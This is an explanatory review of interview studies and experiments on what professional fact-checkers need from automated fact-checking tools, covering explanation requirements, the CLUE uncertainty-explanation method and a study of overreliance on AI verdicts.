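# What fact-checkers need from automated tools: the studies of Isabelle Augenstein, Greta Warren and colleagues

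## How ten fact-checkers were interviewed, and how far the results carry

Independent fact-checkers, at organisations such as Snopes, Poland's Demagog and India's BOOM, investigate public claims, such as a minister's statistic or a photograph going round on WhatsApp, and publish reasoned verdicts on them. The term "fact-checking" also covers an older newsroom job, in which staff look for errors in colleagues' articles before publication. Independent fact-checking grew out of journalism and became a distinct trade over the past twenty years or so. It is small and shrinking. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects worldwide for the Duke Reporters' Lab, down from a high of 464 in 2024.

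Researchers who have watched or interviewed fact-checkers in different countries describe much the same sequence of work. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), an interview study with ten professionals, divides it into four steps, as earlier authors did. Computer scientists divide automated fact-checking, in which software carries out one or more parts of a check, into similar steps.

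| Step | What the fact-checker does | Matching software task |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a claim | Watches social media, debates and tips from readers for statements worth checking | Claim detection |
| Find evidence | Looks for documents, data, images or people that bear on the claim | Evidence retrieval |
| Decide a verdict | Weighs the evidence and settles on a label such as "false", or on a sentence or more | Veracity prediction: a model's output on whether the claim is true, false or something between |
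| Write it up | Sets out the claim, the verdict and the reasons in an article | Explanation generation |

The match is weakest in the last row, because a fact-checker writes for the public about a claim, while explanation software gives reasons for a model's output. Some researchers also count promoting the finished article as a fifth step, but Warren and colleagues leave it out because social media managers usually do it.

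### The project and the gap

Isabelle Augenstein is a professor at the University of Copenhagen who works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. Irina Shklovski, at Copenhagen and at Linköping University in Sweden, studies how people use technology. Greta Warren came to the subject from psychology. Warren's doctorate at University College Dublin, described on Warren's personal website, was on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for an AI system to decide otherwise. Warren joined Augenstein's group in March 2024, three months before the interviews began.

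The European Research Council funds the work through ExplainYourself, a project that started in September 2023. According to *Automatically predicting what’s a fact and what’s not*, a summary in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, models that predict whether a claim is true are mostly opaque neural networks, and the usual way to explain one was to highlight the passage that supported its output. A highlight doesn't show how the model combined the claim, several documents and background knowledge. To address this, ExplainYourself set out to produce explanations that reflect more accurately how a model reaches its output and that are useful to different kinds of user. The second aim required researchers to find out what those users wanted.

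In earlier interviews, fact-checkers had complained about tools that give no reasons. Nicholas Micallef and colleagues suggested in 2022 that explanations might reduce fact-checkers' distrust of such tools, but what those explanations should contain was still largely guesswork, mostly by developers. In a 2020 survey of the field, Neema Kotonya and Francesca Toni listed eight properties that an explanation of a fact-check should have: it should be actionable, causal, coherent, presented in context, interactive, brief, true to what people knew at the time, and impartial. Warren and colleagues find the list useful but object that it reflects what model developers would find satisfactory.

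Experiments had not filled this gap, because researchers ran them almost entirely on laypeople from a few Western countries. In one that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighted words and similar examples did not change how people judged a news story, but made them more likely to follow the system when it was wrong. In another, explanations in ordinary sentences helped laypeople, but not journalists, spot false information. The second result is the stronger reason for new interviews, since it suggests, though from only one experiment, that what works for the public may not work for professionals.

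### The interviews

Warren and colleagues asked three research questions: what fact-checkers consider important when they explain their own decisions, at which steps of a check an explanation from an automated tool would be useful, and how such explanations could meet fact-checkers' needs.

They adapted part of their interview guide from Micallef's study and wrote the rest themselves. It had nineteen questions, and most of the early ones were about a single claim that the interviewee had checked recently. Interviewees described how they searched for evidence, how they reached a verdict, and how they would explain it to an editor and to a reader. This was meant to bring out detailed decisions, which people tend to skip when asked about their work in general. Later questions were about software. For each step that interviewees thought a tool could help with, Warren asked them to imagine an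 AI assistant doing it and say what information it would have to provide.

The team struggled to recruit fact-checkers. It advertised on the mailing lists of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the profession's main international body, and Hacks/Hackers, a network for journalists and technologists. It also advertised on Twitter/X and LinkedIn, and at GlobalFact 11, the fact-checkers' conference in June 2024. More than 200 replies were spurious, which the team recognised from forms completed implausibly fast, dead links to portfolios and incoherent answers. Of the 31 people who expressed genuine interest, the team interviewed ten. (Some machine-written summaries of the paper wrongly give the number of participants as 22.) The team suspects that elections in India, the European Union and the United States kept others from taking part. The interviews took place over Zoom in June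 and July 2024 and lasted about an hour each, and each participant received a $50 voucher.

Five of the ten fact-checkers were women. Three worked in Poland and one each in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India; the tenth divided his work between Ireland and the United States. Eight belonged to fact-checking organisations, and two were freelance investigative journalists who had previously worked for such organisations. They had between two and twelve years of experience, with a median of four.

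For the analysis the authors borrowed from grounded theory, an approach in which researchers build their categories out of the transcripts instead of bringing them along. It went in three stages:

- In open coding, Warren read the transcripts line by line and gave passages short labels, for instance "triangulate verdicts".
- In axial coding, related labels went together under a broader heading such as "multi-tool usage".
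- In selective coding, all three authors discussed the headings, gathered them into larger concepts such as "AI tools for veracity prediction", and matched these to the research questions.

The headings could change as the interviews went on. Several fact-checkers described running the same image through more than one tool when the tools' certainty scores disagreed, and Warren first filed this under "multi-tool usage". The demand to have uncertainty explained became a separate theme once its importance as a distinct subject became clear in later interviews.

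After eight interviews, the researchers judged that they had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. They held two more that were already scheduled, and these supported that judgement. The final themes are listed below, with the number of participants who mentioned each.

| Research question | Theme | Participants (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their own decisions | Quality of evidence | 10 |
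| | Deciding verdicts | 10 |
| | Explanations that vary with the verdict | 6 |
| | Communicating complexity | 9 |
| Where explanations of tools are useful | Claim detection | 6 |
| | Evidence retrieval | 8 |
| | Veracity prediction | 8 |
| | Communicating fact-checks | 4 |
| What explanations should do | Explain processes | 9 |
| | Allow the check to be repeated | 9 |
| | Explain uncertainty | 8 |
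| | Allow the output to be verified | 9 |
| | Reflect how the model really worked (faithfulness) | 3 |

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. They count everyone who mentioned a theme, whether or not they endorsed it, and the people who talked about faithfulness disagreed over how much of it they wanted. The questions probably also raised some of the counts. Interviewees were asked directly what transparency means in fact-checking, which made them likely to bring up showing sources and steps. Once the researchers noticed that interviewees were sensitive to certainty scores, they began asking about those too. There are also small errors in the paper. The text lists four people with views on faithfulness where the table has three, and its list of six users of claim-detection tools includes the same participant twice. None of this damages the argument, but the difference between a count of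 eight and a count of nine should not be treated as meaningful.

### How far ten interviews carry

Warren and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that they interviewed only in English, and that they relied on self-reports. Each limitation needs closer examination than the paper gives it.

The sample covers five continents unevenly, with only one representative each for Asia and South America. The three interviewees in Poland supply roughly half of the longer quotations, and they are three of the four people named as not understanding how tools calculate certainty scores. Participants volunteered by answering an English-language advertisement about AI and explanation that went out mainly through international professional networks, so people with an interest in AI tools and the connections to hear about them are probably over-represented.

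Self-report is especially limited when people are asked about software that does not exist yet. Fact-checkers can describe the explanations they would want from an ideal assistant, but interviews cannot establish whether those explanations would make their checks faster or more accurate.

The researchers argue that fact-checkers around the world share aims and methods, so a few can represent many, at least on narrow questions. Saturation gives this some support, but only within the group they recruited. A ninth and a tenth interviewee found through the same channels cannot show what a fact-checker who speaks no English would have said. Other interview studies provide better support.

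Micallef and colleagues interviewed 21 fact-checkers in 19 countries before ChatGPT existed. They also found that fact-checkers used an assortment of single-purpose tools and were sceptical of automation. Some agreement was to be expected, since Warren's team reused some of the earlier study's questions.

For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022, earlier "Automated, not Automatic"), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations. The interviews took place between December 2021 and February 2022, in English, Slovak or Czech. The team then tested the main problems from the interviews in a survey of 24 people from 21 European organisations, who represented about 62% of the active European organisations that have signed the IFCN's code. *Show Me the Work* has no such second stage. The Central European team also found fact-checkers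 sceptical of full automation, and argued for tools that take over some tasks and leave people in charge. But their interviews fit the four steps less neatly. The team added three stages to the process that AI researchers normally assume, and complained that those researchers neglect the routine monitoring of online spaces, which some earlier studies rank as the hardest part of the job. Two of the five organisations wrote articles on the main arguments around a misleading topic instead of publishing structured checks of single claims.

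For *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating*, Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén (2024) interviewed 17 people at four organisations in the Nordic countries, most in spring 2022 and a few in the winter of 2023–24, after ChatGPT arrived. The interviewees saw AI as helpful for particular tasks but doubted its accuracy. Despite these shared views, the organisations differed in how they used generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Norwegian fact-checkers used it to help with code and data analysis, the Danish organisation did not allow it for gathering evidence, and people in Sweden hardly used it. The conversations behind this comparison lasted only four to twelve minutes each, but that is long enough for someone to report a rule against using a tool.

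The closest match on explanations is Dierickx and Lindén (2023), in *Journalism and Fact-Checking Technologies*, who interviewed fourteen fact-checkers and three newsroom managers in Northern and Western Europe. Their interviewees' main requirements were that a tool respect journalistic ethics, use a transparent and explainable process, and keep a human in the loop. The 2022 Nordic interviews belonged to the same research, so this study is not a further independent confirmation.

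The claim that fact-checkers are alike is fairly well supported for how they check and for their reluctance to hand over the verdict. It is weaker for which software they will accept, since even neighbouring organisations of similar size differ on this. There is support well beyond the ten interviewees for the broad wish for tools that explain their results, but the detailed requirements, including which search terms a tool should disclose, come mainly from these interviews.

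The results are also limited by their date, because the interviewees were describing the chatbots and detection tools of mid-2024. CrowdTangle, one of the monitoring services they relied on, closed that August. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that searches the web for evidence and judges claims less than a day old, and compares it with seven professional fact-checkers on 174 such claims. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (November 2026), Caulfield reports that an AI agent left to check 82 photographs overnight did work that almost no person could match. The material to be checked has changed too, and AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British organisation Full Fact checks, according to its *What’s the harm?* (2026). The ten fact-checkers' comments on what tools can do are therefore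 out of date, but their comments on their obligations to readers should have aged better, because the obligation to show how a verdict was reached doesn't depend on how good the software is.

Other researchers have interviewed fact-checkers more recently. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) draws on 29 fact-checkers from IFCN member organisations and deals with AI and with Community Notes, the system in which social media users write and rate corrections. *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) examines how professionals fit generative AI into verification. Warren's online publication list showed no second interview study of fact-checkers as of February 2026, and the experiment that followed, reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), used non-experts. The project still plans to research the needs of users other than professional fact-checkers,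 according to its report for the period to February 2026, *Explainable and Robust Automatic Fact Checking* (CORDIS).

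## What a tool must show at each step of a fact-check

### Choosing a claim

The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed watched social media for claims. They also used tips from readers to learn of claims they could not see themselves, such as messages in private WhatsApp groups. At one Nigerian organisation, journalists submit claims to an editor, and a weekly meeting picks those that are both popular and checkable.

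Several interviewees used software for this step, such as Logically Accelerate and Rolli, which monitor social media, and a Full Fact tool that flags checkable statements during live debates. Few users cared how these tools worked. A wrongly flagged claim takes up a moment of a fact-checker's attention, and someone who uses several tools may still catch a claim that one of them missed.

The Nigerian journalist had nonetheless worked out a theory of how Full Fact's tool chose sentences. He noticed that it kept picking out those with figures or words like "highest", "lowest" or "the best", and concluded that this was how the algorithm worked. Such a theory helps a user decide how to treat the tool's suggestions, but it can do harm if it is wrong. Someone who believes that the tool catches every sentence with a figure will stop listening for them. False alarms do little harm at this step, but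 missed claims are more serious because nobody sees what the tool systematically passes over. Warren and colleagues warn that automation could magnify existing biases in what fact-checkers choose to check. Listing the keywords behind each selection, with their weights, would help expose these biases.

Many interviewees cared more about price than explanation. The Nigerian journalist's organisation could not afford the premium features of some debate monitors and kept to free tools. Interviewees in Poland, Nigeria and India also preferred free tools on principle, because readers can use them to repeat the check.

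### Finding evidence

Interviewees saw the search for evidence as the core of their job and wanted primary sources: court documents, official statements, datasets, original footage, or the person who first made the claim. For a claim about migration, one Polish fact-checker would go to the migration authorities rather than cite a newspaper that cited them. A Ukrainian journalist avoided news reports because they include interpretation. Primary sources need scrutiny too. The director of a Polish organisation asks whether a dataset answers the question, covers the right period, has been criticised for its methods, and is as close as possible to the raw numbers.

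Automated systems mostly took their evidence from news articles, Wikipedia or previously published fact-checks instead, partly because scans, tables and video were harder for software to process. Many also assessed each document separately, using stance detection, which classifies a text as supporting or contradicting the claim. Such a system would count ten news reports that repeat one press release as ten sources, whereas fact-checkers compare documents with one another and would count them as one.

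This problem is worst for claims about statistics. According to *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), anyone checking such a claim has to work out which dataset it implicitly refers to, then compare, count or add up the entries. A news article may give a number, but it seldom includes the table needed to recalculate it.

Interviewees used narrow tools for this step, to estimate where a photograph was taken, recognise a face or spot automated accounts. Six reported bad experiences asking chatbots for evidence. The Ukrainian journalist and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on Ukrainian public figures and got wrong answers. Chatbots did better on material the fact-checker had already chosen. The Polish director uploaded long documents and asked a chatbot questions about them.

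Language was perhaps the biggest barrier. Tools were less reliable outside English, and the Nigerian journalist found that even in English, most could not understand African accents. An Argentinian fact-checker praised a transcription tool built in Argentina. Forgers faced the same problem, so interviewees in Zimbabwe and India found deepfakes in local languages cruder and easier to spot. A year after the interviews, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that language models were still markedly weak at checking claims in under-represented languages, though the newest models may do better.

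Searching is laborious, so interviewees would accept help with it even without long explanations. They wanted to know why a document was relevant and which passage mattered, so they could look for themselves. An American journalist said she would still open every source to make sure it matched the tool's output.

Sometimes no document settles whether a claim is true, so fact-checkers contact someone who might know. The Ukrainian journalist asked environmental experts whether a figure she could not verify was realistic. Software that works only from documents has to detect such a gap and show which figure is missing, for which year, and who is likely to hold it, because the label "not enough information" does not show a fact-checker whom to contact.

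### Reaching a verdict

Interviewees struggled to explain how they get from evidence to verdict, and some spoke of an instinct built up over years. Their organisations compensate with procedures. One in Poland publishes an article only after the whole team agrees, and the American journalist once repeated a check about seven times as the story went through new drafts.

Although the fact-checkers were reluctant to leave verdicts to software, some already used detectors such as Hive Moderation and TrueMedia.org to estimate whether AI had produced suspicious images, audio or video. A Polish fact-checker found it bizarre to teach readers not to trust what they see online while she herself had to trust black-box tools.

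Warren and colleagues sort the explanations that interviewees wanted at this step into the why, the how and the who.

To explain why it reached a verdict, a tool must link the verdict to particular pieces of evidence. One Polish fact-checker wanted timestamps and screenshots of the moments when a speaker's lips move wrongly. She could check those herself and then show them to her readers, which she can't do with an overall score.

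A tool must show how it worked as a sequence of steps, in terms that a journalist would use. The American journalist recalled a claim-detection tool whose makers had explained their method by linking to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She was fairly technical for a journalist, but she had no idea what it meant. She would have preferred to be told that the tool had searched all of an account's tweets from the past twelve months and narrowed them down by certain keywords.

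The "who" covers a tool's makers, its funding and, above all, the model's training data. Seven of the ten interviewees asked for this, for practical reasons. For example, a Nigerian fact-checker who learns that the training recordings contain few African voices knows to listen again before quoting the transcript. Explanations of single outputs cannot supply this information, so it has to come from the vendor. Many vendors don't disclose it, although standard forms for doing so exist.

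### Publishing the check

The Polish director thought a tool that marked claims true or false without giving reasons would amount to censorship. All ten interviewees talked about giving readers links to their sources, data and tools. One Polish fact-checker directs readers to a website, then to a database, then to page 43, so they can trace every step. Warren and colleagues draw their central requirement, the replicable explanation, from such accounts. Such an explanation must state where the tool looked, how it searched there (including the search terms) and why it chose each source as evidence.

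This demand extends beyond the ten volunteers. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, four of the five commitments in the IFCN's code of principles concern how a check is done rather than its result. Two of those four are transparency of sources and transparency of methodology, which organisations certified by the IFCN have already agreed to.

A published fact-check isn't a full record of the work. The Polish director said that research can be chaotic, while the article has to proceed step by step. Readers don't need to know which searches found nothing, but a fact-checker who takes over a tool's research probably does, in order to see what the tool has already covered.

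The form of an explanation also depends on the verdict. When a claim is false, interviewees explain why, show where the falsehood came from (a misquotation, say, or selected data), and give the correct information. Half-true claims take longer because the article has to supply the context that the claim left out. Some interviewees had dropped unverifiable claims because they lacked information, while others published what they had because they thought the lack of good data behind a popular belief was itself worth reporting. Explanation software mostly produced the same type of explanation regardless of the verdict.

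One-word labels are quick to understand, but most misleading claims are neither true nor false. Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica therefore publish verdicts of a sentence or more. The Polish director liked this format but saw a risk that the choice of verb could imply a judgement that a plain label would not. Developers often leave organisations without labels out of their datasets, and some merge "mixture" and "unproven" into "not enough information", even though excellent evidence can show that a claim is partly true and partly false. Organisations can also disagree about which label to give. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (2025), cite a comparison in which two major organisations showed very little agreement in their ratings. They therefore count a prediction as correct if it is no more than one step away on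 the scale.

### Faithfulness and the eight criteria

The interviewees disagreed about whether a tool's explanation must be faithful to how the software works. Three wanted an explanation they could understand and pass on to readers, even if the software did not work that way. The American journalist feared that a tool might hallucinate its methodology. Warren and colleagues conclude that designers must consider both faithfulness and ease of understanding, and that the right balance depends on the audience and context.

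That gives a designer little to go on, but the interviewees' examples suggest when a tool must show how it works. The Polish fact-checker who cared least about the inner workings was talking about clues in a video. If a tool points to a mismatch between lips and sound at fourteen seconds, she can check for it herself, however the model found it. The American was talking about a method. Fact-checkers can't tell from the output that a search never happened, and they won't read a year of tweets if they believe the tool has already done so. A tool's account of its search therefore has to be true. Developers can ensure this by having the software log its queries and the pages it opened, instead of asking a model to describe them afterwards.

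The eight criteria in Kotonya and Toni's *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (2020) came mostly from a general list of requirements for explaining machine learning. They added impartiality, drawing on the literature on journalism. They assessed ten systems and found none that was actionable, causal or chronological. Warren and colleagues report limited support from their interviews for five of the criteria: coherence, causality, context, impartiality and brevity. The match on causality is loose, because Kotonya and Toni meant that a system should contain a full causal model of how its inputs lead to its outputs. The interviewees wanted reasoning that follows logically, which a tool could provide without such a model.

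Warren and colleagues disagree with Kotonya and Toni mainly about brevity, arguing that an explanation should not leave out details a fact-checker needs to repeat the check. Kotonya and Toni asked for all necessary information with as little redundancy as possible, which leaves room for details such as search terms, since someone who wants to repeat the search needs them. But they also counted systems as brief when the output was a few highlighted words or a rule, and nobody can repeat a check from those. The Polish fact-checker with the page references had a workable compromise. His articles open with a short list of arguments that must lead to the verdict, followed by the detail.

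Kotonya and Toni had already called for explanations that cover every stage of a check and state what evidence is missing. In the interviews, professional fact-checkers gave their reasons for needing these explanations.

### A constructed example

In this invented case, a politician says that immigration has doubled under a government that took office in January 2022. One tool returns "False, 74%". The fact-checker cannot tell from this which statistics the tool used, for which years, or whether it used any at all, so she has to start from the beginning. A second tool returns the following:

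> The verdict is "misleading". Immigration rose by 45% between 2021 and 2024, from 118,000 to 171,000 (national statistics office, table M-3, row "long-term arrivals"). Asylum applications, which the interior ministry counts separately, roughly doubled, from 21,000 to 43,000 (the ministry's asylum report for 2024, page 12). The tool searched the statistics office's website for "long-term arrivals" and the ministry's for "asylum applications". It chose table M-3 because the table covers everyone who stays longer than a year, and divided 171,000 by 118,000 to calculate the rise. It set aside four news articles that repeat the claim without a source. Two points remain open. Border closures reduced arrivals in 2021, and compared with 2019 (150,000) the rise is 14%. The politician's own source is also unknown, and a fact-checker could ask the party's press office for it. This check was made with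 [tool maker, version and date]. Most of the tool's training text was in English, so its translation of the row headings needs checking.

This output may still be wrong. If the fact-checker opens table M-3 and finds that it includes citizens returning from abroad, she knows that the 45% describes the wrong group and needs replacing. Her readers can follow the same links. The verdict also matters less than in the first output, because an editor who prefers "half-true" can use the same material to argue for it.

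### Which gaps have narrowed

Warren and colleagues compared the explanations that fact-checkers needed with the methods that researchers had developed by 2024:

| Step | What fact-checkers needed to see | Explanation methods then available |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a claim | Search keywords; which features counted | Scores and rankings of importance |
| Find evidence | Search terms; sources checked; relevance and credibility of each | Importance scores; heat maps over images; small changes to the input that alter the output |
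| Decide a verdict | Evidence used; sources of uncertainty; path of reasoning | Highlighted words; heat maps; extracted rules; summaries; small changes to the input that alter the output |
| Write it up | Search terms; how to repeat the check; detail suited to verdict and context | Highlighted words; importance scores; heat maps; probes of the model's internal layers; generated text |

Most of the methods in the right-hand column show which part of the input influenced the output, but not where the input came from. Later work has done more to narrow this gap than any other.

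The system that Altoe and colleagues built lets journalists inspect its intermediate steps. A language model turns the claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five assuming that the claim is true and five assuming that it is false, and gives a reason for each. The system then retrieves up to ten web pages per question, summarises them, and answers each question with yes, no or unverified. The last stage is less open, because a classifier converts the tally of answers into a label, and a language model then writes an article to fit that label. Of 103 journalists recruited online, 90% rated the process at least adequately transparent, but they judged it from a description and sample outputs, without trying the system on their own claims. Some asked for clear criteria for selecting sources and assessing bias, which is fair because the system uses a search engine's top results, excluding only a list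 of blocked sites. The system works only in English and took 15 to 16 minutes per claim.

*Data Journalist Agent* (2026) comes closer to replicability for statistics. It links every number in a generated story to the line of code that produced it, and every contextual statement to a web address. Its developers present this as traceability rather than proof of correctness, and a reader could repeat a calculation without noticing that it uses the wrong table. Progress on primary sources is also partial. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) extracts evidence from published fact-checks with the help of the sources they cite, which include data, reports and transcripts. This should help when an old claim is repeated, but only if someone has already checked it.

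*Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) lets a fact-checker correct the model's reasoning as well as read it. The model writes out its steps, the fact-checker comments on them, and an editing module deletes or rewrites the faulty ones before the model continues from the corrected text. In one example, the model working alone had used an inauthentic source as evidence, although professionals had cited it only to show where the claim was spreading. Evaluators preferred editing the reasoning this way to correcting the model in conversation. The corrections influence the verdict, but this doesn't prove that the written steps alone determined it.

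Writing the article has proved harder to automate. QRAFT, a system of cooperating language-model agents, drafts full fact-checking articles by imitating how professionals write them, but experts judged its drafts worse than articles by fact-checkers. According to MBZUAI's *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles*, an account from the developers' university in Abu Dhabi, the experts said they would have to check every argument against the cited sources, which would take nearly as long as writing the article themselves. They did find the drafts useful for ideas about structure. But in Altoe and colleagues' study, 81% of journalists' ratings put machine-written summaries level with or above human ones for credibility and rigour. These journalists did not have to publish the summaries under their own names, which may partly explain why they were more favourable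 than the experts.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) made article writing a shared task, in which teams compete on the same problem. Teams received the claim, the verdict and the evidence, so the task tested only the final step. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, describe how they came second of eleven teams with a fill-in template made up of an opening, a sentence copied from each source after the words "According to", and a conclusion. The template outscored the drafts they generated with small language models, though a larger model might have beaten it. But a string of copied sentences makes no argument, and a scoring method that ranks it second is a poor guide to whether an editor could publish the result. *SoK* finds the same problem across the field, where automated systems routinely generate justifications without any stated criterion for what makes one correct.

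## Explaining uncertainty and showing the evidence: a method and an experiment

Tools that predict whether a claim is true, or whether a photograph is fake, often attach a certainty score to the result. Some fact-checkers told Warren and colleagues that they compared scores across tools but couldn't interpret the differences, such as 65 versus 74 confidence. Two tools may calculate certainty in different ways. Their scores also don't measure the quality of the evidence, so a model can assign 95% certainty to a verdict based on one bad web page.

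Interviewees wanted reasons for doubt that they could follow up, which a score of 65 does not give them. For example, if a fact-checker learns that the author of a source has had papers retracted, she can look up the retractions and find a better source.

### How CLUE explains a model's doubt

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method from Augenstein's group that gets a language model to explain in ordinary sentences what raises or lowers its confidence in a verdict. Jingyi Sun, then Augenstein's doctoral student, and Warren contributed equally to the paper.

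CLUE starts with a claim and two passages of evidence. The model assigns a probability to each of three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. From these probabilities CLUE calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its bets:

$$u(X) = -\sum_{i=1}^{3} P(y_i \mid X)\,\log P(y_i \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the claim with its evidence, and $P(y_i \mid X)$ is the probability of label $y_i$. The uncertainty $u$ is zero when one label gets all the probability, and reaches its maximum of $\log 3$, about 1.1, when each label gets a third.

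Next, CLUE looks for the phrases behind the verdict using the language model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each word draws on every other word. It takes these weights from the part of the model's last layer that matters most for its answer, and searches for clusters of words with strong links between two texts. It compares the claim with each passage, and the two passages with each other. Each cluster yields a pair of phrases, which a second model (GPT-4o in the main tests) labels as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

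Finally, CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt with three worked examples. The model gives its verdict and explains how each pair raises or lowers its certainty. In a variant called steering, CLUE also weakens the model's attention to all words outside these pairs while the model writes.

CLUE measures the total uncertainty and finds phrases that matter for the verdict, but it never measures how much a particular pair of phrases raises or lowers the uncertainty. It relies on the model's own account for that.

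### How good the explanations are

Sun and colleagues compared CLUE with a plain prompt that asked the model to find the important agreements and conflicts by itself. They used three open models with 9 to 14 billion parameters and 600 claims from each of two datasets. HealthVer pairs health claims with extracts from scientific abstracts, and DRUID pairs claims from fact-checking websites with passages from the web.

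To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input, one at a time. They recorded how much each new word changed the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it. Faithful explanations should mention influential words more often than others. With the plain prompt, the correlation between influence and mention was negative for every model on both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13. CLUE with steering made it positive, from 0.02 to 0.10, and four of the six results were clearly distinguishable from zero. But even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation, so an explanation from CLUE is still a poor guide to what made the model uncertain.

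Improving the model may help more than improving the method. On HealthVer, a small reasoning model scored 0.12 with the plain prompt alone, higher than any of the three main models scored with CLUE. CLUE with steering raised the small model's score to 0.18.

The team also asked twelve crowdworkers to rank three explanations for each of forty claims. Two of the three came from variants of CLUE, so random ranking would have put CLUE first 67% of the time. The crowdworkers put it first 68% of the time for overall quality and 76% for avoiding redundancy, where it may have a small advantage. The other criteria fell within that range. The team presents these results as a consistent preference for CLUE, but the raters agreed with one another very little on most criteria.

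A manual check of 150 phrase pairs found that 35 contained at least one phrase that was incomplete or too vague to mean much, such as "D" where the text had "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 86% of the pairs correctly, and most of its errors carried over into the finished explanations.

CLUE also covers only part of what the fact-checkers asked for. It can point to two passages that contradict each other, but it can't report that an author has had papers retracted unless one of the passages mentions it. It doesn't deal with uncertainty that comes from missing evidence. The full method also needs access to a model's internal weights, so developers can't use it with commercial models available only through a company's interface.

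### A windmill and a certainty of 31%

One example comes from the materials for Warren's experiment, which used CLUE to generate some of its explanations. The claim is that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The first passage of evidence is about a meme that attributed this view to the Canadian professor Thomas Homer-Dixon. The meme left out part of the quotation. According to the missing part, a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The second passage states that turbines produce at least as much energy over their lifetime as it takes to make them. The model predicted "false", with a certainty of 31%.

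The 31% score is probably not the probability of the label the model chose. The model had three labels, "true", "false" and "not enough information", so the one it chose should have a probability of at least 33%. In the experiment's appendix, the team says it measured uncertainty by entropy, as in the formula above, but gives no rule for converting entropy into a percentage.

The choice of rule greatly affects the score. A common rule divides the entropy by its maximum and subtracts the result from one. Under this rule, a model that gives "false" a probability of 74%, and the other two labels 13% each, gets a certainty of 31%. If the team instead subtracted the entropy itself from one, an even split between "true" and "false" would also get 31%. Depending on the rule, then, the same score could mean a probability of 74% for the verdict or only 50%. Participants couldn't have worked out which.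 Their instructions described a score of 99% as very high confidence that the verdict was correct and 1% as very low confidence, so many of them probably took 31% to mean that the verdict was more likely wrong than right. The fact-checker's question about 65 and 74 applies here too.

CLUE's explanation of the 31% gives three reasons:

- The headline of the first passage denies that a professor said windmills will never repay their energy. This contradicts the claim and raises the certainty.
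- The words "never generate" and what follows them agree with the claim and lower the certainty.
- "Expended to" in the evidence matches "invested in building" in the claim, which also lowers the certainty.

The second reason repeats words from the headline in the first but leaves out the denial, so the explanation counts the same sentence both for and against the claim. The third reason shows only that both texts are about energy use. All three leave out the difference between good and bad sites, which is the best reason to hesitate because the claim is only that a windmill *could* fail to generate as much energy as it took to build.

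The team also had the model explain its verdict on the same claim without CLUE. That explanation does mention the sites, as well as the second passage. A fact-checker would learn more from it about why the verdict is doubtful than from the CLUE explanation, even though only the CLUE explanation was written to explain doubt.

### The experiment

The experiment tested whether explanations like these help people decide when to accept a model's verdict. It focused mainly on overreliance, the acceptance of a system's output when it is wrong. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the version of the study published at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

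The 208 participants were crowdworkers, all native English speakers from six countries. Each judged eight real claims, including the one about the windmill. The model was right about four and wrong about four, and in each set its certainty was above 50% for two claims and below 50% for the other two. Participants saw the claim, the verdict and the score, and could click to open two passages of evidence on the same page. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. One group got CLUE's explanations of the uncertainty, another got explanations of the verdict, and the third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. The researchers had lightly edited the longer explanations to make them similar in length and structure.

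For each claim, participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. In a pilot, the team had asked whether the claim was true or false, but participants read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the team changed the question.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
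| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Decisions for which people said they used the evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
| Decisions for which people said they used the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Overall, participants used the prediction 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they could only partly tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

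The researchers expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. The group that received them accepted the fewest wrong predictions, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The team had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so a smaller one may exist. The group that received explanations of uncertainty also used correct predictions slightly less often, so if its lower overreliance is real, it may reflect general caution more than better judgement.

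Participants liked the explanations more than they benefited from them. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the two kinds of explanation 3.8 and 3.9, and the restated verdict 3.3. Some found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing, which is understandable in the windmill case. Others said a mismatch between the explanation and the evidence had helped them spot the AI's errors.

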